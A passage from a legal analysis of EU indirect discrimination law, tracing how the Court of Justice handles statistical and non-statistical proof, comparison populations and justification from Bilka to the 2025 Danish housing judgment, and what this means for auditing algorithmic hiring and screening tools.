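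The Court does not always narrow the population this far. In the case on German overtime pay discussed next, it counted every part-time worker as adversely affected, although only those who worked overtime lost money under the rule. The collective agreement required the employer to spread overtime as evenly as possible across its staff, which may explain the difference. The two judgments, issued less than nine months apart, still leave unclear whether an automated system "affects" everyone it scores or only those for whom the score made a difference.

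### *KfH*: women in the majority on both sides

In the older part-time cases, the national court usually had a group of part-timers who were mostly women, and it could assume that most full-timers were men. That assumption was wrong at KfH, a German dialysis provider with more than 5,000 staff. Its collective agreement gave a 30% overtime bonus only for hours beyond a full-timer's normal working time, which averaged 38.5 hours a week. Two nurses sued (C-184/22 and C-185/22). One had a 40% contract, or 15.4 hours a week, and would have had to work about 23 extra hours in a week before she earned the bonus.

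The Court of Justice (EuGH in German) set out the employer's figures in *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024). Part-timers were 52.78% of the staff. Women made up 76.96% of all staff, 84.74% of part-timers and 68.20% of full-timers. The rule favoured the full-timers, who were also mostly women. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether the claim could succeed only if the full-time staff included considerably more men than women.

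The percentages are enough to calculate how many women and men worked part-time. The table applies them to a workforce of exactly 5,000.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 2,236 | 403 | 85% |
| Full-time | 1,610 | 751 | 68% |
| All staff | 3,846 | 1,154 | 77% |
| **Proportion working part-time** | **58%** | **35%** | |

Women were 1.66 times as likely as men to work part-time, and 0.64 times as likely to work full-time. Women were still the majority of full-timers, but only because KfH employed more women than men.

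The Court held that the better-off group need not consist mostly of men. The directive defines indirect discrimination as a disadvantage to one sex compared with the other, so a particular disadvantage to women is enough. The Court noted, as the European Commission had, that only 35% of the men worked part-time and that the proportion among women was apparently considerably higher. The German court had to check the proportion among women.

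The opposite answer would have made such claims almost impossible in workplaces where most staff are women. Even if every man at KfH had worked full-time, more than 70% of the women would have had to work part-time for men to outnumber women among the full-timers.

The judgment adds a third data point to *Brachner* and *Seymour-Smith*. The Court treated rates of 58% and 35% as apparently sufficient, which is a relative risk of 1.66, lower than the 2.3 in *Brachner*. This is weak evidence for a cut-off, because the Court never stated the women's rate and left the finding to the German judges.

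The Court also declined to turn such figures into a rule, because the directive's definition of indirect discrimination takes a qualitative approach and contains no quantitative elements. This is its clearest statement on the point so far. A national court must examine all the relevant qualitative factors to decide whether the measure is by its nature liable to put one sex at a particular disadvantage. Statistics are only one kind of evidence it may use.

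The Federal Labour Court had also asked about *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021), in which the Court held that the ban on disability discrimination can protect some disabled workers against less favourable treatment than other disabled workers. KfH's rule likewise treated many women worse than other women. The Court found the earlier judgment irrelevant because the nurses' complaint concerned the treatment of women compared with men. It added that, in social security, the ban on sex discrimination covers only differences between the sexes.

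### The German court's final ruling

The Federal Labour Court decided one nurse's case on 5 December 2024 and largely found in her favour. She received the credit of nearly 39 hours that she had requested on her working time account. That credit did not depend on a comparison between men and women, because EU law separately prohibits employers from treating part-timers worse than comparable full-timers without an objective reason, and the Court of Justice had rejected both justifications put to it. The finding of sex discrimination also entitled her to compensation, and she received €250 of the €4,485 she had claimed.

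Published accounts of this ruling give different percentages for women's share of the part-time employees because they count different populations. Lutz's *German Federal Labour Court on discrimination in overtime bonuses* reports 84.74%, which is the share among all part-timers at all of KfH's sites, as the Court of Justice recorded. Global Workplace Insider, an employment law blog, gives more than 90%, which is the share among only the part-timers within the scope of the collective agreement. The part-timers outside the agreement must therefore have included proportionately more men.

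The higher figure fits the Court's method better because the overtime rule applied only to people covered by the agreement. But it gives only women's share of the covered part-timers, and the relative risk also depends on women's share of everyone covered. If 90% of the covered part-timers were women and women were 77% of all covered staff, a woman would be 2.7 times as likely as a man to work part-time. If women were 85% of covered staff, she would be only 1.6 times as likely. If an auditor reported "over 90%" without women's share of all covered staff, readers could not tell whether the disparity was large or moderate.

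### Why majorities fail small minorities

The German court asked the Court of Justice about a condition resembling the second half of negative dominance, a test that requires the protected group to be a majority of the disadvantaged and a minority of the advantaged. Women at KfH met the first condition, as 84.74% of the disadvantaged, but not the second, as 68.20% of the advantaged. *KfH* removed the second condition, at least in sex discrimination cases.

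The idea behind the first condition persists. In *Alcampo*, the Court of Justice restated its preferred method but then concluded that the rule did not disadvantage a category of workers "predominantly made up of women", which describes the composition of the harmed group. The preferred method compares rates of harm, and a rule can harm women at a higher rate even if most of the people harmed are men, as in *Seymour-Smith*.

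Wachter and colleagues use two imaginary companies to show how a majority test affects minorities. Company A has 55 women and 55 men, and company B has 100 white and 10 black employees. Each adopts a rule that harms every member of the protected group. The table shows how many other employees the rule must also harm before the company no longer has to justify it. The last row applies a stricter test, in which the protected group must make up at least 80% of those harmed, roughly the share in *Elbal Moreno*.

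| Test that the company wants to avoid failing | Company A: men harmed | Company B: white staff harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rates must be equal | 55 of 55 | 100 of 100 |
| Protected group must not be a majority of those harmed | 55 of 55 | 10 of 100 |
| Protected group must be below 80% of those harmed | 14 of 55 | 3 of 100 |

In company A, the majority test and the equal-rates test give the same result, because the two groups are the same size. In company B, the majority test lets the company harm all its black employees as long as it also harms one white employee in ten. Under the 80% version, harming three white employees in a hundred is enough.

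Wachter and colleagues give a historical explanation for the majority test. EU discrimination law began with sex discrimination, and women were about half of the population in the early cases that shaped it. American law developed mainly around race, where the groups differed greatly in size and a majority test would have visibly failed. The researchers argue that the early EU judgments should not bind later courts, and that judges should test for demographic disparity instead.

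The Court's preferred method already avoids the problem, because it would compare a harm rate of 100% with one of 10%. Courts would only have to apply the method consistently.

### Groups defined by two characteristics

Even when it uses the right population, a court will compare only groups that it recognises. In *Parris*, the case about an Irish survivor's pension, younger gay men could meet the scheme's deadline, and so could heterosexual men of the claimant's age. The claimant could not, because of the combination of his age and sexual orientation.

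The Court nevertheless assessed each ground separately and, according to Wachter and colleagues, declined to create a new category of discrimination to fit the facts. The directives mention that women are often victims of multiple discrimination but provide no way to compare people on two grounds at once.

A fixed threshold would make the consequences of this ruling worse. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the software selects 40 white men, 40 white women, 40 black men and 28 black women. It selects 34% of all women and 40% of all men, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio for black and white applicants is also 0.85. Both ratios exceed 0.80, so the software would pass a four-fifths test on sex and on ethnic origin. But black women are selected at only 0.70 times the rate of any other group.

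The Court's method counts everyone to whom the rule applies, including the men the software screened. This makes it hard for a claimant to avoid *Parris* by comparing black women with white women and relying on ethnic origin alone. *Roca Álvarez* gives a little support for looking at part of a group because, as Wachter and colleagues note, the Court accepted a claim about the unfavourable treatment of a sub-category of men. That sub-category did not depend on a second protected ground, so the judgment doesn't contradict *Parris*. It still makes sense for an auditor to report the combined groups, because their figures show where a system's errors lie even if a court would not treat each combination as a separate ground of claim.

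### Who counts when a platform shows a job advertisement

Wachter and colleagues ask who falls within the reach of Google, Facebook or Amazon when one of them advertises a product or ranks search results. For a job that Amazon advertises, one could argue for using statistics on the whole world, on all applicants, or only on qualified applicants. They say the choice depends on the facts of each case, and that an advertiser's intended audience may narrow the reach.

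The choice of population can reverse which group appears disadvantaged. Suppose an employer pays a platform to advertise a job in a country where 500,000 men and 500,000 women use the platform. The platform's software selects 60,000 men and 40,000 women to see the advertisement. Of these, 600 men and 300 women apply, of whom 300 men and 180 women have the required qualifications. The employer's software then selects 90 men and 54 women for interview.

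| Comparison population | Men | Women | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users in the country | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.018% | 0.011% | 0.60 |
| Users who saw the advertisement | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.15% | 0.135% | 0.90 |
| Applicants | 600 | 300 | 15% | 18% | 1.20 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 180 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

The same 144 interviews can give ratios from 0.60 to 1.20. *Allonby*, *Voß* and *Alcampo* suggest that a court should start from the rule the claimant challenges, then identify the people it applied to.

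If a woman challenges how the platform distributed the advertisement, the relevant population is the users the software chose among, and the disadvantage is that a user does not see the advertisement. It reached 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. Using figures for users worldwide would be wrong for the same reason that Berlin figures were insufficient in *Voß*. If 57% of users worldwide were men, using those figures would raise the ratio to 0.88, although nothing about the advertisement had changed. Since Directive 2004/113 excludes the content of advertising, she would probably have to rely on Directive 2006/54, which covers access to work, and show that access to work includes the choice of who sees a vacancy.

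If she challenges the employer's software, the comparison is between male and female applicants, and the women did better. She would have no claim, though a rejected man might consider one. But applicant figures are incomplete where a requirement deters people from applying, as Lufthansa's height rule may have done.

An employer may argue that only qualified applicants are in a comparable situation, and Wachter and colleagues report that parties have made similar arguments before. Limiting the comparison in this way is reasonable if the job needs the qualification and the claimant does not challenge it, but not if the complaint is about the qualification itself or if the software decides who is qualified. In the latter case, the comparison would exclude people whom the software had wrongly rejected.

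The ratio of 0.60 in the first row of the table is the product of three others: 0.67 for seeing the advertisement, 0.75 for deciding to apply after seeing it, and 1.20 for getting an interview. No single rule corresponds to the overall ratio. The platform controlled the first step, users decided for themselves whether to apply, and the employer controlled the last step. A woman who challenged the whole result would meet the obstacle that defeated Allonby's pay claim, because no single body was responsible for all of it.

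## When the Court decides without statistics

Every ratio calculated so far requires counts of people in two groups, which claimants often don't have. EU law still lets them bring a claim, relying on the wording of a rule and on common knowledge about the people it affects. A court may also weigh a defendant's secrecy in the claimant's favour.

### Rules that are liable to harm a group

John O'Flynn, an Irish citizen who had worked in Britain, buried his son in Ireland. The British authorities refused him a funeral payment because the scheme covered only burials and cremations in the United Kingdom. His case concerned the free movement of workers, which rules out discrimination by nationality. In *O'Flynn* (1996), the Court of Justice reasoned, without any figures, that migrant workers are the most likely to bury a relative abroad because they keep links with their country of origin. It held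 that a rule is indirectly discriminatory, unless justified, if it is "intrinsically liable" to affect migrant workers more than national workers and so risks putting migrant workers at a particular disadvantage. A court need not find that the rule harms a substantially higher proportion of migrant workers in practice.

The EU legislature then moved in the same direction. In 1997, Directive 97/80 on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases had defined indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that disadvantages "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The European Commission modelled its drafts of the 2000 directives on *O'Flynn* instead. The new definition covered rules that "would put" people at a particular disadvantage, and later sex discrimination directives adopted it too. The legislature thus chose a definition that claimants can satisfy without proving a proportion,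 rather than adding a percentage to the old one. A court could treat a ratio below some figure as enough for a presumption of discrimination, but it could not require such a ratio from every claimant unless the legislature changed the directives.

Sometimes the Court can see the disadvantage from the rule itself. Julia Schnorbus applied for the practical training that German lawyers must complete. The state of Hesse had too few places and gave priority to applicants who had done compulsory military or civilian service, which only men had to do. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the Court held that the provisions were themselves evidence of indirect discrimination, because women could not benefit from the priority. Schnorbus still lost, because the Court accepted that the priority only made up for the time men had lost in service, and it delayed other applicants by twelve months at most.

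Statistics could not have added much in *Schnorbus*, since no woman could have received the priority. *O'Flynn* depends on a plausible but unchecked assumption about how migrant families behave. Proof that rests on such an assumption is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge of the group.

### When the employer holds the figures

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for things such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees could not tell how the company calculated their supplements. Their union produced figures for 157 workers, in which men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The Court held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women's average pay is lower than men's, the employer must prove that the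 system does not discriminate.

In *Danfoss*, the Court did not require the pay gap to be considerable. Women's average pay was about 0.94 of men's, which looks like a smaller gap than in *Seymour-Smith*, where women qualified for protection at 0.89 of the men's rate. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. *Danfoss* suggests that secrecy about how a system works can reduce how much the claimant has to show. The Court also reasoned that if the employer used flexibility to reward the quality of people's work and this systematically favoured men, it must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. An employer that trains software on managers' past ratings could face the same reasoning.

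*Enderby* (1993) applied a similar approach to whole professions. Pamela Enderby, a speech therapist in the British health service, earned £10,106 a year. She argued that her job was of equal value to those of a clinical psychologist who earned £12,527 and a pharmacist who earned £14,106. Nearly all speech therapists were women. The Court held that an employer must justify an appreciable difference in pay between two jobs of equal value if significant statistics show that almost all the workers in one job are women and most of those in the other are men. Enderby did not have to identify a rule that kept women out of the better-paid professions.

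Both claimants had some statistics, but many claimants have none. Patrick Kelly was refused a place on a master's course in social science at University College Dublin and believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman admitted. He asked for the other candidates' applications and scoring sheets. In *Kelly* (2011), the Court held that EU law gave him no right to see them in order to establish a presumption of discrimination. But it added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the burden-of-proof rule, and that the national court had to prevent this while taking account of the other candidates' confidentiality.

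Galina Meister had even less information. She was a systems engineer of Russian origin whose qualifications matched a German company's advertisement for a software developer. The company rejected her twice without an interview, advertising the post again in between, and did not tell her whether it had hired anyone. She alleged discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin. In *Meister* (2012), the Court repeated that she had no right to the information, but it listed facts that could support a presumption of discrimination, including the company's refusal to give her any access at all, its acceptance that she had the required expertise, and its failure to interview her either time. The Court also restated that claimants may prove indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics.

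In practice, a company's refusal to disclose information is weak evidence of discrimination. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013 because it did not think the company's silence supported a presumption of discrimination in her case. A defendant with damaging figures may therefore be safer withholding them than disclosing them.

*Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019) helps claimants more, because it lets them use less precise figures. Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan had worked for the Medical University of Vienna on a series of fixed-term contracts. Austrian law normally allowed universities to employ full-time staff on such contracts for six years and part-time staff for eight, so part-timers could wait longer for a permanent post. She argued that this harmed women. The Court held that general statistics on the national labour market could be enough if she could not get specific data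 on the workers affected by the law, or could get it only with difficulty.

*Schuch-Ghannadan* is hard to reconcile with *Alcampo*, in which the Court rejected a figure of 90.15% because it did not describe the people whom the pension rule harmed. The outcomes may differ because *Schuch-Ghannadan* interpreted the burden-of-proof article in Directive 2006/54, which the state social security directive in *Alcampo* lacks. Another possible reason is that the Austrian law treated every part-time worker at a university differently, whereas the Spanish rule harmed only the few people who had an accident. Even with these explanations, a claimant cannot know how closely general figures must relate to the contested rule.

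When a party does offer statistics, the national court must check whether they cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term effect. This test comes from *Enderby*. The Court used it in *Seymour-Smith* and returned to it in the Danish housing judgment of December 2025.

### Ethnic origin and the demand for a concrete comparison

Proof without statistics matters most for ethnic origin, because many employers and public authorities in the EU don't record it. The Court has been inconsistent in such cases.

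In *CHEZ* (2015), the electricity company put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.70 metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma herself, complained that she could not read hers. Without requiring a count of customers, the Court considered it enough that the company used the practice only in districts known to have mainly Roma populations, which made it liable to affect Roma people in considerably greater proportions. The company also claimed that tampering with meters there was common knowledge, but it had not given the Bulgarian court evidence of it. The Court told the Bulgarian judges to make sure that such a refusal to provide evidence did not undermine the directive.

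The Bulgarian court had also asked whether "particular disadvantage" covered only serious, obvious or especially significant inequality. The Court of Justice replied that it did not, so a minor harm can qualify. The phrase means that it is particularly people of a given ethnic origin who are at a disadvantage. But the next paragraph of the judgment repeats the old formula about a rule that disadvantages "far more" people with the protected characteristic than without it, so *CHEZ* leaves it unclear how unevenly the harm must fall.

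Two years later, in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court required more to establish discrimination. Jyske Finans, a Danish lender, asked for extra proof of identity from customers whose driving licences showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had to provide it, but his partner, who was born in Denmark and applied for the same car loan, did not. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, because a state may contain several ethnic groups. It also rejected the claim of indirect discrimination. According to slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, it did so because no specific comparison had shown that people of a particular ethnic origin were at a disadvantage.

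Under *O'Flynn*, the Court could have inferred a disadvantage for ethnic minorities without statistics, because people born outside Europe are more likely than others in Denmark to belong to an ethnic minority, just as migrant workers are more likely than others to bury relatives abroad. The Court did not do this, and it did not say what the comparison would have needed to contain.

*Maniero* (2018) had a similar result. Heiko Jonny Maniero, an Italian citizen born in Germany, had a law degree from a university in Armenia. A German foundation refused him a scholarship because he had not passed the first German state examination in law. The Court held that nothing in the case showed that the requirement affected any ethnic group more than others. That conclusion is easier to defend, since everyone with a foreign law degree was in the same position, whatever their origin. Maniero's claim was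 weaker than Huskic's, because Huskic could identify a group of people with foreign origins that the lender's rule singled out.

### The Danish housing law

The Court's Grand Chamber, the formation of 15 judges that hears important cases, returned to these questions in the Danish housing case named after the town of Slagelse. The full Spanish text of the judgment, the Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea's *Sentencia de 18 de diciembre de 2025* (2025), explains how the Danish law worked.

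Danish law classifies a housing area as "vulnerable" if it meets at least two of four socioeconomic criteria, such as having more than 40% of working-age residents outside work and education. If, in addition, more than 50% of its residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", it is a "parallel society". After five years as a parallel society, it becomes a "transformation area", and its landlord and municipality must plan to reduce public family housing to at most 40% of all homes there by 2030, for example by selling or demolishing buildings. The law does not require such a plan for areas that are only vulnerable. Danish statisticians count the EU states and some other countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, as Western, and all remaining countries as non-Western. People born in Denmark can count as descendants, and many of the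 immigrants and descendants counted as non-Western are Danish citizens.

The case concerned two estates. In Ringparken, the Slagelse area that contains the Schackenborgvænge estate, 55.6% of residents were in the non-Western category. The landlord decided to sell 136 homes in Schackenborgvænge and terminated 17 leases under rules that let tenants stay only if they had a certain income and no recent criminal offence. It sued five tenants who refused to leave. In Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen, where 80% of residents were in that category, eleven tenants challenged the ministry's approval of a plan to sell two of the four blocks. All eleven were Danish citizens, and nine had lived there for more than twenty years.

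Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court in February 2025 that the Danish law discriminated directly. According to Eurojus' *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, she compared residents of areas that Danish law had labelled "ghettos" with residents of vulnerable areas. The Court used the same comparison but left the conclusion to the Danish judges.

The Court's reasoning on direct discrimination did not require any count of evictions. The 50% criterion appeared decisive, because an area that met all four socioeconomic criteria escaped the duty if its non-Western share was lower. Neither nationality nor country of birth alone is enough to establish ethnic origin, as *Jyske Finans* had held, but the Danish category combined them with a division between Western and non-Western countries. The Court also held that a category can concern ethnic origin even if it covers many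 ethnic groups. Otherwise a government could avoid the directive by discriminating against several groups at once. The Danish judges could look at the preparatory papers for the law, one of which described a parallel society among people "of non-Western origin".

The less favourable treatment was a greater risk of losing one's home. The Court derived this risk from the law's provisions on ending leases, and it did not matter whether the tenants who lost their homes were in the non-Western category. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025), the law is directly discriminatory if its adoption was "based on the ethnic origin of the majority of the inhabitants" and it treats everyone in those areas less favourably than residents of comparable areas. If the tenants raise a presumption of direct discrimination, the ministry has to show that ethnic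 origin played no part.

### What the Court said about indirect discrimination

If the Danish judges did not find direct discrimination, they had to consider indirect discrimination. The Court held that a rule need not disadvantage only one ethnic group. The Danish version of Directive 2000/43 refers to persons of a "specific" (*bestemt*) ethnic origin, but other versions, including the English one, do not. A narrow reading would also defeat the directive's purpose. This weakens the objection, based on earlier judgments, that a rule affecting people with foreign roots in general does not disadvantage any "particular" origin. Huskic might have a stronger case today, although he would still have to show that the lender's rule mainly affected ethnic minorities.

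The Court gave no number and did not explain how to measure the disadvantage. It left the permitted means of proof to national law, and left the Danish judges to check the quality of any statistics.

The 50% criterion guarantees some disparity. Non-Western residents make up more than half of every transformation area and at most half of every comparable vulnerable area. Excluding areas that crossed the line during the five years, they must therefore make up more than 50% of the people exposed to the duty and at most 50% of those not exposed. The table shows the result for two invented estates of 1,000 residents each, one on each side of the line.

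| Non-Western share in the exposed estate | Non-Western share in the other estate | Non-Western residents exposed | Other residents exposed | Ratio of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1.02 |
| 55.6% | 45% | 55.3% | 44.7% | 1.24 |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 4.00 |

A judge can therefore know from the text of the law that people in the non-Western category face the greater risk, but needs population figures to know how much greater it is. Those figures would describe only the category as a whole. But the Court's ruling requires a disadvantage to "persons belonging to certain ethnic groups", and some groups in the category may live mainly in areas below the line.

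If the tenants show a particular disadvantage, the Court requires Denmark to justify the law with precise data supporting its argument that the law is suitable and necessary. States have broad discretion in housing policy, and integrating people from outside the EU can be a legitimate aim. But the Court held that this aim cannot justify applying the law to EU citizens, which seems to deprive Denmark of its main justification against the eleven Copenhagen tenants.

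For everyone else, the Danish judges had to ask whether reducing public housing actually promotes social cohesion, and whether the law was consistent, since vulnerable areas with similar problems had no duty to reduce theirs. They also had to consider whether a less burdensome measure would work equally well and whether the harm was excessive. Losing a home is one of the most serious interferences with the right to respect for the home. Suitable rehousing could reduce the harm, while many years of lawful residence counted in the tenants' favour. The Court let tenants prove disadvantage by any means but expected data from the government, which is reasonable because the government has it.

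### Criticism of the ruling

Karin de Vries and Sarah Ganty, in EU Law Analysis (2026), welcomed the broader view of ethnic origin but criticised the Court for keeping the approach of *Jyske Finans*. They objected to the idea that the law protects only ethnically homogeneous groups. The Court now accepts that several groups can suffer the same discrimination, but a claimant must still connect the disadvantage to ethnic groups before the comparison begins.

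In *When Context Disappears*, Atalay (2026) argues that the Court overlooked what the Danish policy does. Calling an area a parallel society helps justify selling its public housing, so the stigma and the loss of homes are a single harm. The Court separated them, treating the risk of eviction as the less favourable treatment and saying that the Danish judges "could" also examine whether the label was stigmatising and whether the law relied on stereotypes. It then treated Denmark's housing aims as part of its integration aims. Atalay fears that other governments will use housing policy against minorities from outside the EU and defend it in the same way.

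The criticism is partly fair. The Court considered context, such as the preparatory papers and how long people had lived in their homes. But it made some of the most important context optional, even though defenders of case-by-case judgement rely on courts to weigh such facts. A fixed ratio would not have accounted for the stigma either.

Denmark's Supreme Court has since decided a similar case, about the Nøjsomhed estate in Helsingør. In January 2020 the landlord had told tenants in seven stairwells that they had to move out so that it could rebuild. On 23 November 2026 the court upheld a 2022 judgment against the tenants. According to its notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), using the non-Western criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnicity. On indirect discrimination, the court found no information in the case that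 could establish that the terminations were discriminatory, according to its summary as quoted in the newspaper report *Højesteret* (B.T., 2026).

A preliminary ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's (2025) press release on Ćapeta's opinion. The Danish court could still reach this result because the Court of Justice had left the assessment to national judges. The finding on indirect discrimination concerned the terminations in seven stairwells, whereas the comparison in the Slagelse case was between whole areas on either side of the 50% line. The tenants were free to use any kind of evidence, but the court found none in the case.

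### Whether this approach works for algorithms

These cases mostly concern rules that a person wrote, applied or could describe. A judge could read the burial condition in *O'Flynn* and picture whom it would affect. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that judges usually lack that kind of common knowledge about software.

Even a familiar input can mislead a judge about which group an algorithm disadvantages. Suppose a recruitment tool counts career breaks against applicants, and 300 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have had one. A judge who reasoned as in *O'Flynn* would expect the tool to disadvantage women. But the tool may have learned to ignore breaks for applicants with recent training. If 80% of the women with breaks and 10% of the men with breaks have such training, the tool would reject 60 women and 90 men because of a break, and so disadvantage men. A human recruiter might make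 the same exception, but could probably explain it. In a model with hundreds of inputs, such interactions may be visible only in the results.

The opposite error is more worrying for claimants. A tool can disadvantage a group through a combination of inputs that looks harmless, and the claimant then has no rule like Hesse's to point to. *Schuch-Ghannadan* may not help either. National statistics can replace missing data on part-time workers because governments count them, but no government publishes how a particular model scores men and women.

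Flexible proof can suit algorithms as well as human rules, because people make many of the choices behind an algorithm and often write them down. An employer may set the software to reject anyone who cannot work evenings, or train it to predict who will stay longest in a job. A court can assess the likely effect of those choices on women or carers without knowing the model's internal weights.

With software, unlike with a human decision-maker, an expert who has access can also submit the same application twice, changing only the name or the age, and compare the scores. The directives do not exclude this test, since claimants may use any means of proof. The test shows only whether the model reacts to the altered detail. A model that ignores names could still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes or schools, which is typical of indirect discrimination.

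To show unequal effects of that kind, the claimant needs the outcomes by group, which the company usually has or could calculate. Data protection law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, but an explanation of one rejection does not include the selection rates. *Danfoss* suits such systems better than *Meister* because it requires the employer to explain an opaque system. However, the claimant must first show an average difference, and a rejected applicant rarely knows what happened to anyone else.

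National courts could make better use of the inference in *Meister*. An employer whose software logs every score can usually calculate selection rates for men and women in minutes, so a court could reasonably give more weight to its refusal to produce them than to a refusal by an employer that would have to search through paper files. A company may truthfully reply that it has never recorded ethnic origin. A claimant might then follow *CHEZ* and compare how often a lender refuses people in districts known to be mainly Roma with how often it refuses people elsewhere. The lender would still hold the refusal figures, but it could no longer object that it had never collected the data needed for the comparison.

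## Justification and proportionality

Even if a claimant shows that a rule puts her group at a particular disadvantage, the defendant can still win by justifying the rule. Schnorbus lost although no woman could benefit from the rule she challenged, and the claimants in *Seymour-Smith* lost although they had shown a disadvantage. So even if a directive set a threshold ratio of 0.80, a company with a ratio of 0.50 might win because it could justify its rule, and one with 0.79 might lose because it could not.

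### The test from *Bilka*

Bilka defended its pension rule by saying that it wanted few part-timers, because they tended to refuse to work in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The Court of Justice left the German judges to assess that explanation, but according to the case note *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, it required the company's measures to "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking" and to be appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. The directives now refer to a "legitimate aim" instead of a real need. Mulder (2021), in *Indirect sex discrimination in employment*, a report for the European Commission, considers this wording somewhat broader but notes that the Court often still looks for a real need.

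Tobler finds that the Court accepts most aims fairly easily and is much more demanding about the means. Still, the defendant has to prove that the aim is genuine. In *CHEZ*, preventing electricity theft was a legitimate aim, but the company had to establish that meter tampering had occurred in the district, how widespread it was, and that a major risk remained. In *WABE* (2021), a German childcare company that banned visible religious signs had to show that it needed a policy of neutrality, for instance because of parents' wishes.

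A measure is appropriate if it helps to achieve its aim. In *Kücükdeveci* (2010), an age discrimination case, work done before the age of 25 did not count towards notice periods under German law. The rule was meant to make it easier for employers to dismiss young workers, who could be expected to be more mobile. But it could also shorten the notice of older workers who had joined the company before they were 25, so the Court held that the rule was not appropriate to its aim.

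A measure is necessary if no alternative with a smaller disparate effect, or without one, would achieve the same purpose. Tobler stresses that a measure which is merely convenient or desirable fails this test. In *Elbal Moreno*, Spain wanted to protect a pension system funded by contributions. It already reduced part-timers' pensions in proportion to their hours, and it also made them contribute for longer to qualify. The Court accepted the aim but suspected that Spain could achieve it in a less onerous way.

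### Employers, unions and legislators

How strictly the Court applies the test has depended partly on who made the rule. An employer has to connect its rule to the work. One of the criteria in *Danfoss* was flexibility. If that meant willingness to work varying hours, women with children might score lower, but the company could still reward it by showing that the work required it. The Court was more generous about seniority, which it thought generally brought experience and better performance. It was stricter later, in *Nimz*, where the employer argued that full-time staff acquired skills more quickly than part-timers. The Court called this a mere generalisation and required the employer to show how much experience a given number of hours added in that job.

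The social partners (the unions and employers that negotiate collective agreements) are subject to the same prohibition. The case note *Maria Kowalska v Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg* reports that the Court applied it in *Kowalska* to a clause in a collective agreement that let employers deny part-timers a severance grant. The social partners can pursue aims of their own, and Mulder lists good industrial relations among those the Court has recognised. But an employer cannot defend a collective agreement by relying on the government's reasons. In *Krüger*, the case about a nurse's Christmas bonus, the employer relied on broad social policy aims. The trade union law firm Thompsons reports that the Court refused to accept them as a justification for unequal pay.

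The Court has given legislators more freedom than employers. In *Nolte*, it held that Germany could exclude minor jobs from compulsory insurance because the legislature could reasonably consider the exclusion necessary for its social policy. The Court treated the same category of work differently in Krüger's case, where an employer was responsible. In a 1991 case against Belgium, the Court accepted unemployment and sickness benefits that varied with a claimant's dependants and living arrangements, although these rules disadvantaged women. Mulder reports criticism that the Court diluted the test in such cases by asking only whether a government could reasonably think its measure suitable.

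More recent judgments have reduced the difference. In *Brachner*, the Court rejected the argument that Austria could withhold a pension increase from people who had contributed less or would draw their pensions for longer. The increase was meant to reflect consumer prices, which had nothing to do with either fact. Mulder concludes that the standard may now be much the same for employers and legislators, who differ mainly in the aims they may pursue. A private company using screening software should expect the stricter standard in any case. A public authority might argue that the legislature had chosen the software's criteria as a matter of social policy.

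### Costs, generalisations and consistency

*Steinicke* (2003) involved most of the arguments defendants have used. Germany let public servants aged 55 and over halve their hours before retirement and topped up their pay, but only if they had worked full-time for at least three of the previous five years. Erika Steinicke, an employment officer, had worked mostly part-time since the birth of her child in 1976. About 90% of part-timers in the German public sector were women. Her employer said that the scheme freed up jobs, and that including part-timers would cost money and make planning harder.

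The Court of Justice (2003) accepted that creating jobs was a legitimate aim. But mere generalisations about a measure's capacity to encourage recruitment were not evidence that it worked, as the Court had already held in *Seymour-Smith* and *Kutz-Bauer*. The scheme also excluded part-timers, who were already making room for others in the labour market. This exclusion would have discouraged people from going part-time, which worked against the aim of creating jobs.

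The Court repeated the rule from *Roks* and *Kutz-Bauer* that budgets may influence which social policies a state adopts, but saving money cannot itself be the aim that justifies discrimination. Otherwise, equal treatment would vary "in time and place according to the state of the public finances". The Court added that the employer could not justify discrimination solely by the higher cost of removing it. It took the same view of savings in *Schönheit*, the case on part-time officials' pensions.

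Defendants often rephrase a cost argument as one about good management, and sometimes this works. In *Jørgensen* (2000), a Danish doctor challenged a cap on the turnover of small specialist practices. Her turnover was low because of her domestic responsibilities, which affected many more women than men. According to the case note *Jorgensen v Foreningen Speciallaeger and another*, the Court of Justice repeated that budgets alone were not a sufficient justification, but said that managing public spending on specialist care soundly and guaranteeing people's access to it might be. In the English case *Heskett* (2020), the Court of Appeal asked whether an employer's aim was solely to avoid increased costs, which would make it illegitimate. According to Shoosmiths' *Can discrimination be justified on the grounds of costs alone*, the court nevertheless accepted that an employer may need to reduce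 its staff costs to balance its books. Cutting costs is hard to distinguish from lacking money, so a well-advised employer will say that it lacked money.

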